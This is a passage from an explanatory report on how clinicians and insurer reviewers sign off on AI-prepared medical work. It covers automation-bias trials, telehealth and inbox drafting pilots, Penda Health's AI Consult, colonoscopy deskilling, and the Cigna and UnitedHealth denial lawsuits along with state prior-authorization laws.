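| Dratsch and colleagues | Planted wrong ratings of mammograms | 20–46% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Wrong answers that CORA gave without any planting | 34% |
| Electrocardiogram study | False automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation | About 75% |

These shares are not exactly comparable. In the mammogram and dermatology studies, a clinician could miss an error either by trusting the AI or by not knowing the right answer. Chanda and colleagues separate these two causes. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. In 48 of those, the physician had already given the right answer; physicians kept it in 31 and gave it up in 17, about a third. In the other 44, the physician had also started out wrong, and none ended up right.

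### Why the results differ

The reviewer's skill explains part of the variation. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 medical students in which 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with AI and 32.4% without it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. People who know less than the AI have the most to gain from its help, but their lack of knowledge also makes it hard for them to check its answers. A clinic that assigns sign-off to its most junior staff to save money would therefore probably get the least protection from their review.

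The information on the screen also matters, and more isn't always better. CORA displayed sources so that physicians could check its answers. When physicians thought that at least one source supported a wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only eight of 23 cases. When they saw no support, they kept it in 23 of 25. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to think that its sources supported it. But the same thing could happen with a prescription. Software might recommend renewing a patient's lisinopril and cite a real guideline that supports the drug for high blood pressure. The guideline would be correct but would contain no information about whether this patient fainted last week.

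Written explanations carry the same risk. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that giving a reason for an AI's decision doesn't consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes makes people trust wrong advice more. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* focuses on how the format of the explanation affects radiologists' decisions. The FDA's approach to decision-support software relies on clinicians being able to review the basis for a recommendation, but an explanation can also persuade them that they don't need to check it.

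Whether physicians answer before or after seeing the AI's output could affect the result. Chanda's physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's, the order Amoei and colleagues recommend for keeping the second opinion independent. This preserved some correct answers but also many wrong ones. Biro's physicians saw the draft first, as they would under ordinary sign-off, and caught about as large a share of the errors as Chanda's did. The tasks were too different for this comparison to show which order is better. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial that compared the two orders on the same kind of task, and both helped.

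*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, a paper on liability, says that heavy workloads, complicated tasks and time pressure all make automation bias more likely. Physicians in Goh's diagnosis trial took a median of nearly nine minutes per case with GPT-4, and those in the management trial took more than 13 minutes on average. Someone reviewing 60 prescription renewals in a morning has about four minutes for each, even without interruptions. None of these trials randomly varied the time available, so they don't show how many more errors a reviewer would miss at that pace.

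Training might help, but nobody has found a simple technique that works. Barone and colleagues describe an analysis of chat logs that compared physicians who pasted in the whole case, copied selected parts, wrote their own summaries or typed short searches. No approach was associated with higher scores. Google suggests that training would help g-AMIE's reviewers, which is plausible, but its study didn't test this.

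### What simulations can't show

A simulation leaves out much of what a doctor might contribute, such as noticing a swollen ankle or remembering the patient. But a telehealth physician who approves renewals from a file can't do those things either, so a written case imitates that kind of sign-off fairly well.

Errors were also far more common in Biro's simulation, at four in 18 drafts, than a clinic would tolerate. The catch rate could be lower in practice, because reviewers may be less alert when errors are rarer. It could also be higher, because a real patient might be hurt and the physician might get the blame, a responsibility the g-AMIE reviewers had to imagine.

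Most trials have also used fixed written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes. It tested AI that gives spoken suggestions while the physician is talking to the patient. It too found signs that physicians relied too much on the AI, although the consultations were still simulated.

A large trial with real patients shows that test scores can be a poor guide to health outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on 9,691 patients at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya in 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide primary care but are not physicians, to work with or without help from a language model. Expert reviewers then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

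Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore showed no clear benefit, and reviewers found no sign of harm. Many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician decides, so a better decision often makes no measurable difference two weeks later.

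The Kenyan trial compared clinicians with and without AI, so it did not test whether sign-off protects patients. To test that, researchers would have to use the AI in every case and randomly assign only some cases to a reviewer. If treatment failed for 2% of patients without sign-off and 1.5% with it, a trial would need roughly 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it assigned whole clinics instead of individual cases. A trial of prescription renewals would need even more, because serious harm is probably much rarer than 2%.

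## AI-prepared care signed by clinicians: evidence from clinics

Clinics that already use AI have records of what their clinicians did with its output. These records are harder to interpret than experimental results, because nobody planted the errors and the right answer is often unknown. But they cover real patients and clinicians working at close to their normal pace.

AI output reaches clinicians in several ways. Some telehealth companies have an AI interview the patient before a clinician approves the plan. Some consumer health assistants give advice directly but refer the user to a clinician for a prescription. In hospitals and clinics, software inside the electronic health record drafts messages and notes, or comments on a clinician's orders.

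### Telehealth visits that start with an AI interview

Cedars-Sinai Connect is a virtual urgent care clinic in Los Angeles. Before the visit, the patient answers questions about symptoms, such as pain when urinating, in a structured chat. The software suggests a diagnosis and any prescriptions, tests or referrals if its confidence level is high enough. A physician then talks to the patient by video and makes the final decision, with the AI's suggestions available on the screen.

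Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, compared the AI's suggestions with the physicians' final decisions. The study covered 461 visits, according to UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality*. Physician graders rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77% of visits and the treating physicians' decisions optimal in 67%. The two scored equally in 68% of visits, the AI scored higher in 21%, and the physician in 11%. K Health, which supplied the software, funded the study, and the graders knew which recommendations came from the AI.

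Cedars-Sinai's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025), emphasized that the AI's recommendations had received higher grades than the physicians'. This would show that physicians made the AI's plans worse only if they had read the plans and rejected them, and nobody knows whether they did. In ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care*, co-senior author Caroline Goldzweig says the study's "major uncertainty" is whether physicians scrolled down far enough to see the suggestions.

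If the physicians didn't scroll down to the AI's suggestions, the study compared two separate opinions and is not evidence about review. A log of which suggestions each physician opened would have settled whether they did. Not reading the suggestions was also fairly safe in this clinic, because the physician was talking to the patient and making a plan anyway, but a physician who approves renewals from a queue has no other plan to use.

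The comparison also left out visits in which the AI wasn't confident enough to recommend anything. Those are probably the visits where a physician contributes the most.

A much larger set of records gives a rough idea of how often clinicians depart from the AI. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* cites 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which the clinician could see the AI's list of possible diagnoses. Clinicians chose the AI's first diagnosis in 60.9% of visits, another diagnosis on its list in 23.3%, and one that wasn't on the list in the remaining 15.8%. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, so a clinician who accepted a wrong diagnosis because the AI had suggested it would count as agreeing.

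Neither set of figures includes the time clinicians spent on the AI's work. The best estimate of the time saved is still about 40%, from the g-AMIE simulation.

### Assistants that hand the patient to a clinician

Doctronic promotes its public chatbot as a 24-hour digital clinician and offers physician consultations for an extra fee, according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. Outside the Utah renewal pilot, a user who wants a prescription needs a clinician to issue it. Besides signing, that clinician can question the patient and start again if the chatbot has misunderstood. But users who don't pay for the consultation get advice that no clinician has checked. There is little public data on how long these consultations take or how often the doctor disagrees with the chatbot.

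The closest measurements come from a primary care clinic in Boston that tried a similar hand-off between April and November 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the first test of Google's AMIE with real patients. One hundred adults with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and told them about possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. Their clinician received the full transcript and a summary.

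A separate physician watched every chat by screen share and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress. The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they did speak to three patients about something in their chats, in one case because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Zero stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, though two people turned out to want help with an excluded problem they hadn't given as the reason for their booking. A service open to the public would often see patients with such problems.

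AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases that Brodeur and colleagues analysed, and its first choice was right in 55. Graders who didn't know which were which found the AI's and the clinicians' diagnoses and plans similar in overall quality, though the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. But the clinicians had received AMIE's list before the visit, so the two sets of diagnoses weren't independent. In 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE may have influenced the diagnosis it was scored against. In the 46 cases where a test did confirm the diagnosis, AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower but still high.

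Clinicians returned 60 surveys. In 16 of them (27%), they said they hadn't had a chance to look at the transcript or summary before the visit. Research staff had to email the transcripts, and a system built into the EHR would probably work better. In the other 44 surveys, clinicians found the material helpful 75% of the time and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did 57% of the time. A few compared it with the work of a third-year medical student.

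Some services supervise the chatbot more closely. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French health insurer Alan. A physician must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. If the patient reads the reply before the physician rates it, the rating is a very quick retrospective review. It may be fast enough to correct bad advice before the patient acts on it, but it requires physicians to be on duty whenever the chatbot is available.

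### Drafts inside the health record

Hospitals have mostly tried AI drafts for replies to patient messages. The clinician opens a message in the EHR, sees a suggested reply, and can edit it or write their own. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, which often used GPT-4, clinicians ignored most of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

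*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, from 2024, has figures by profession. The average clinician used 20% of the available drafts.

| Who was replying | Average share of drafts used |
|---|---|
| Primary care pharmacists | 44% |
| Primary care physicians and advanced practice clinicians | 15% |
| Primary care nurses | 11% |
| Gastroenterology nurses | 29% |
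| Gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice clinicians | 24% |

That 20% gives equal weight to people who received very few drafts. Counting every draft equally, clinicians used only about one in seven.

The drafts didn't clearly save time either. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a 2024 study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health, linked the drafts to a 22% increase in reading time, 18% longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. Physicians still liked having a compassionate starting point. Newer models may write drafts that need less work.

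These figures show that clinicians weren't sending whatever the software wrote, but they are consistent with the simulation in which most physicians missed planted errors. A physician can reject six drafts for being too long and then miss a wrong dose in the seventh. Rejecting a draft is also easy when typing "yes, keep taking it" takes ten seconds. Writing a prescription renewal from scratch takes longer than pressing approve, so I expect clinicians to accept many more of those drafts.

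Many clinics now use an ambient scribe, which is software that listens to the visit and writes the note. The clinician who signs the note was in the room, so they can compare it with what they remember, at least if they read it the same day. That makes the note easier to check than a chatbot's summary used to approve a renewal, since the approving physician has no memory of the conversation.

### AI that checks the clinician's orders

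Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, reverses the order of sign-off. The clinician makes the diagnosis and writes the prescription, and the AI checks them for mistakes. The tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and reads the record whenever the clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one offers optional advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but can then continue without changing anything.

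WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the AI decision support tool. A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had access.

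| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to prevent one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The figures imply that graders found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, a useful improvement that still leaves many errors. Even when the tool's last mark on the treatment was green, graders found a treatment error in about a third of visits, so a clinic couldn't safely treat a green mark as a second sign-off.

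Some of these errors may be differences of opinion. When two physicians graded the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error scored 0.22, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The graders also saw only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so part of the gain may reflect better documentation rather than better care. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

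The most useful finding for sign-off is that clinicians' attention to red alerts depended heavily on management. During the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left almost as many problems unresolved as clinicians who couldn't. Penda then sped up the software, appointed colleagues as coaches, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. Among clinicians who could see the alerts, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved one fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group without access. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could easily be chance, and 13% afterwards. Paying attention also took time, as the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

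The timing of the check also mattered, because clinicians found it awkward to take back a plan they had explained to the patient. Penda had considered running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan. A physician who reviews an AI's plan after the patient has seen it may feel the same reluctance.

The randomized trial described earlier followed in the same network from April to July 2025, without extra incentives to use the tool. It found no clear effect on treatment failure. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

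Experts in that trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, also examined 1,000 red alerts. They considered the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought 71.6% of these responses were unjustified. Refusals can't account for all the unjustified responses, so many clinicians must have made some of the recommended changes but skipped others that mattered.

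### What happens to attention when alerts are routine

Prescribing software had the same problem long before chatbots. It warns prescribers about allergies, interactions and doses, usually with a box they can dismiss. Van der Sijs and colleagues found in their 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts.

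Many overrides are sensible, such as when a patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble. Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 outpatient alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Clinicians overrode about 53% of them, and reviewers judged about half of a sample of the overrides appropriate. But the reviewers judged only 12% of overrides appropriate for alerts about patients with poor kidney function, which would matter most to someone taking lisinopril with failing kidneys.

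Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in the same visit (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, 2017). Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when the same ones kept coming back.

Dismissing an alert and carelessly signing a bad draft are slightly different failures, since the first ignores the software and the second trusts it too much. In both cases, the clinician takes the quickest way to the next task. A clinic that adds warnings to its AI-drafted renewals could have both problems if a doctor clicks through the warning and then approves the draft.

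### Whether clinicians lose skill

A reviewer also needs to be able to do the work without the AI. The best-known evidence that this ability can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

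The study was observational, so it cannot confirm the obvious explanation, that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to point things out. Other things changed at the same time. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have paid less attention on days without the AI. No one has shown whether the effect lasts, or whether it applies to decisions about medicines.

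Penda's results suggest the opposite. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who couldn't. Korom and colleagues think clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the AI pointed them out. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to keep the alert from appearing. Penda didn't remove the tool to test whether the improvement would last without it.

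The two systems also give their input at different points. At Penda, clinicians made their own decision before the AI commented on it, so they kept practising that skill. The colonoscopy system marked suspicious areas while the doctor was still looking. Ordinary sign-off is closer to the colonoscopy system, because the clinician starts with the AI's answer.

If approving AI drafts weakens clinicians' judgment, the clinic may not notice. Clinicians would approve more renewals and change fewer, but the same would happen if the AI improved. To tell the difference, the clinic could regularly give clinicians some cases without the AI's recommendation and track how well they do.

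## Insurers and billing offices: AI recommendations and human reviewers

Insurers had clinicians sign off on software recommendations years before chatbots could draft a prescription, and they do it on a far larger scale. In 2024 they made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that the US government pays to cover people on Medicare, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. Lawsuits and government audits have revealed some of what those clinicians do before they sign.

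### From request to decision

Suppose an 81-year-old man in a Medicare Advantage plan breaks his hip. After surgery, his hospital wants to send him to a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and physiotherapy to people who aren't ready to go home. His plan almost certainly requires prior authorization, since KFF reports that 95% of members are in plans that do. The request typically goes through these steps:

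1. Hospital staff send the diagnosis, the service they want and the supporting notes, by web portal, electronic link or fax. Software extracts the details and confirms that he is a member.
2. The software compares the request with the coverage criteria, such as whether he needs skilled nursing or therapy every day, and can approve the stay itself if everything matches.
3. Otherwise a nurse reads the file. The nurse can ask for more documents or approve the stay, but usually can't refuse it on medical grounds.
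4. A physician who works for the insurer takes the remaining cases. The physician may telephone the hospital doctor, then approves the stay or issues an adverse determination.
5. If the patient or hospital appeals, a different physician at the insurer looks again. If that physician also refuses, the plan must send the case to an outside reviewer.

Since January 2026, federal rules have given Medicare Advantage insurers seven days to decide a standard request and 72 hours for an urgent one.

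AI can contribute at every step. It can pull facts from a scanned therapy note, point out an unmet criterion or predict how many days the man will need to stay. Its decision takes effect without a human reviewer only in the second step, but its work also affects what the nurse and physician see. If the software misses a line saying that he can't climb the stairs to his bedroom, the nurse may receive a summary that doesn't mention the problem.

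A claim for payment after treatment usually goes through fewer steps. The insurer's software checks whether the procedure code fits the diagnosis code, and it may have little other information.

### AI in the billing office

Hospitals and clinics have good reason to automate their side of this exchange. Physicians complete an average of 40 prior authorization requests a week, according to an American Medical Association survey reported in The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny*. An executive at CommonSpirit Health, a large hospital system, said the initial refusals it received totaled $3 billion in billed charges.

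Coding software reads the visit note and suggests codes for the diagnosis and the service. If a doctor orders a blood test to monitor kidney disease but the claim lists only a routine check-up, the insurer's software may flag the mismatch, and the insurer may wrongly refuse to pay. Coding software could prevent this by catching the missing diagnosis. It could also suggest a more serious diagnosis than the note supports, which would raise the bill. Medicare Advantage insurers also have an incentive to overstate diagnoses, because the government pays them more for sicker members.

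Language models can also draft the letter that explains why a patient needs a treatment. For a patient with back pain, a model might write that he has tried six weeks of physiotherapy, because such letters usually include that claim, when his file mentions only two visits. If the doctor signs without noticing the error, the insurer's software finds the physiotherapy criterion met and approves the request without any person having checked the claim. A rule requiring a person to handle refusals wouldn't catch this error, because the request was approved.

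### Cigna's PxDx reviews

The insurer Cigna checks claims using a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Both sides in the main lawsuit describe it in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). According to Cigna, PxDx speeds up approval of covered services and identifies claims that lack a diagnosis code accepted under Cigna's coverage policy. Those claims go to a medical director, a physician employed by Cigna, who can approve the denial after reviewing the procedure, diagnosis code, policy and other basic claim information.

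The plaintiffs allege that the review was a formality in which Cigna's doctors refused claims in batches without opening patients' files. They say the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The figures come from a 2023 investigation by the news organization ProPublica. Because 1.2 seconds is an average, the doctors may not have looked at each claim individually. A doctor who spent ten minutes on a batch of 500 would have the same average.

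Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, but its statement in the joint report doesn't give another. It also argues that reviews can be quick because its coverage policies already reflect the medical literature. That is reasonable if the reviewer only has to check whether a code is on a list. A physician adds almost nothing to that check, and software applies the list the same way every time. But a code may be missing because the patient didn't need the test or because someone filled in the form badly, and finding out which may require the patient's file. If Cigna treats the mismatch as a clerical problem, it can ask for a corrected claim. If it refuses the claim as medically unnecessary, California law requires a qualified licensed professional to make that decision.

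No court has found that PxDx broke the law. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that Cigna hadn't used PxDx to review the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. Cigna showed that it had never sent them the letter that follows a PxDx refusal, and they offered no contrary evidence. Kisting-Leung's refused ultrasound is therefore a poor example of what PxDx does.

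Drozd also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. He let the other plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duty to follow their plans' terms and act in members' interests, and let some of them sue under California's unfair competition law. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

One more plaintiff left the case in August 2026, so two remain (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). On October 30 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent three million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Both sides proposed giving Cigna until January 11, 2027 to oppose that request. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar suit in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The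 Cigna Group*, shares much of the same evidence.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The program in the UnitedHealth case makes predictions instead of checking codes. nH Predict, built by the company's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with about six million earlier patients to estimate how many days of care the patient should need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that the suit grew out of the care of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

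The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the nH Predict tool replace its physicians' decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth division, denied this in Becker's report *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. They said the tool helps families and providers understand what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan.

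Both accounts could be partly true. A physician may have signed every refusal and still relied on the predicted date. Internal documents described by the newsletter set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the program's prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. The target may have applied to an average across many patients, but it would still have discouraged staff from giving a slow-healing patient another week.

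Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had told members in plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs can therefore try to prove that members paid for human decisions and didn't get them.

Discovery in the case could produce unusually good evidence about sign-off. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. It doesn't have to reveal the program's source code or data. The magistrate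 judge did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions at all.

In August, UnitedHealth and the plaintiffs were disputing whether the company could add a late defence based on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The defence matters because one way the plaintiffs want to measure their loss is by how much members overpaid for their plans (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to ask to represent other members, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

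### The Senate report and the inspector general's audits

In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS handled requests for post-acute care, which is care in a nursing facility, rehabilitation hospital or similar place after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of these requests in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The Minnesota court cited the report as confirming that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

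Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* quotes the staff's conclusion that the data suggested insurers were "substituting judgment about medical necessity with a calculation about financial gain". The rise in refusals is well documented, but the report doesn't isolate its cause. Insurers had suspended some prior authorization early in the pandemic, which could have made 2020 an unusually lenient year. The staff also recommended rules to keep predictive technology from unduly influencing human reviewers, so they evidently didn't think a reviewer's presence was enough.

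In June 2026, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published newer figures on requests that 19 Medicare Advantage companies handled in June 2024. The table combines HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* with a companion report described by MedCity News (2026).

| Type of care requested | Share refused | Share of appealed refusals that insurers reversed |
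|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 95% |
| Skilled nursing facility, handled by naviHealth | 14% | 97% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 66% at UnitedHealth, 54% at Humana, 51% at CVS, 41% elsewhere | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 80% at CVS, 72% at Humana, 71% at UnitedHealth, 42% elsewhere | 36% |

The figures in the first two rows count requests to enter a facility, while the Lokken suit is mainly about cutting off payment for people who are already there. These figures therefore don't prove that nH Predict fails, though people often cite them as proof. UnitedHealth gave the Minnesota court sworn evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for the rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals in the last two rows, where refusals are much more common. Other software may play a part there, but an insurer can clearly refuse most requests without nH Predict.

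### What reversals on appeal can show

The 95% reversal rate covers only the refusals that someone challenged, so it isn't the error rate for all refusals. Out of 1,000 requests for a nursing facility, the insurers refused about 120. Patients or their providers appealed about 22 of those refusals but not the other 98, and the insurers reversed about 21 of the 22.

The 98 unchallenged refusals could have been wrong more or less often than the 22 that were appealed. Hospitals probably appeal the cases they expect to win, in which case the reversal rate would overstate the share of the other refusals that were wrong. But some patients with equally good cases may have gone home, run out of energy or died without an appeal. From these data, the share of all refusals that were wrong can only be placed between about 17%, if every unchallenged refusal was correct, and about 99%, if none was.

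A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the hospital may have sent a missing therapy note with the appeal. Cigna makes this argument about PxDx, saying its medical directors would reverse a refusal if new information showed that the patient needed the service. Still, the inspector general concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients medically necessary care, which is hard to dispute when the insurers reversed almost every decision they re-examined. Appeals also can't be used to estimate how often insurers approve care by mistake, since approvals aren't appealed.

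The "90% error rate" for nH Predict is much weaker. The plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Only 0.18% of refusals would then have been reversed, which is almost no evidence about the rest. The complaint against Cigna uses the same 0.2% for Cigna members, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. The appeal rate was 18% in the inspector general's data and about 12% across Medicare Advantage in 2023, so 0.2% may be far too low for nursing-facility care.

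If AI makes appeals almost effortless to write, hospitals will probably file more of them, including weaker ones. The share of appeals that succeed could then fall even if insurers decide exactly as they do now. An insurer could cite that fall as evidence that its reviews had improved, so regulators would also need to track the share of refusals that are appealed.

### Software may approve, but a person must refuse

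Regulators have responded mostly by restricting the use of software to refuse care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or other qualified professional must make those decisions after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law doesn't require anyone to review an approval.

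Other states have followed with different wording. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a software vendor's blog post, lists Washington, Texas, Arizona and Maryland. The wording matters most when a clinician signs a refusal without reading the file. The last column below is an interpretation of each rule's wording and isn't based on a court decision.

| State law | Rule | Would an unread signature comply? |
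|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A qualified professional decides after considering the patient's circumstances | Probably not |
| Arizona HB 2175, in force since July 2026 | A medical director reviews each medical-necessity refusal individually and may not rely solely on another source's recommendation | Probably not |
| Texas SB 815, in force since September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination, wholly or partly | Unclear, because "partly" might cover a recommendation that a person accepts |
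| Washington SB 5395 | AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal, and a licensed practitioner must decide | Possibly, if the signature counts as a decision |

SB 1120, California's law for insurers, requires more of the reviewer than AB 1979, the state's new law for clinics, which protects only the ability to exercise judgment. Neither law sets a minimum review time. State insurance laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage or to the self-funded employer plans that cover most Americans with insurance through work. SB 1120 took effect after the refusals at issue in the Cigna case, where the plaintiffs rely on an older California provision that already reserved these decisions for licensed professionals.

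Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay but can't end coverage on the prediction alone. Before an insurer refuses care on medical grounds, a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise must review the case.

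Treating approvals and refusals differently makes sense because a mistaken refusal is usually worse for the patient than a mistaken approval. Automatic approval also gives patients an answer sooner and leaves clinicians more time for difficult cases. But approving a useless or risky treatment can still do harm. An unnecessary spinal injection, for example, puts the patient at risk and costs money.

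The rule also leaves software with considerable power over refusals, because the software selects which requests a person sees. Those requests arrive marked as failing a criterion, so a reviewer who trusts the software too much will tend to refuse them. If the software neither approves a request nor forwards it promptly, the delay affects the patient much as a refusal would.

### Medicare's WISeR experiment

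CMS is now testing a version of this arrangement in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorization. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in January 2026 and should run for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One technology company in each state reviews requests for about a dozen kinds of treatment that CMS chose because of concerns about waste and fraud, including skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and steroid injections in the spine. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, CMS says that an appropriately licensed clinician must recommend any refusal to pay, and that AI doesn't make the final decision to refuse.

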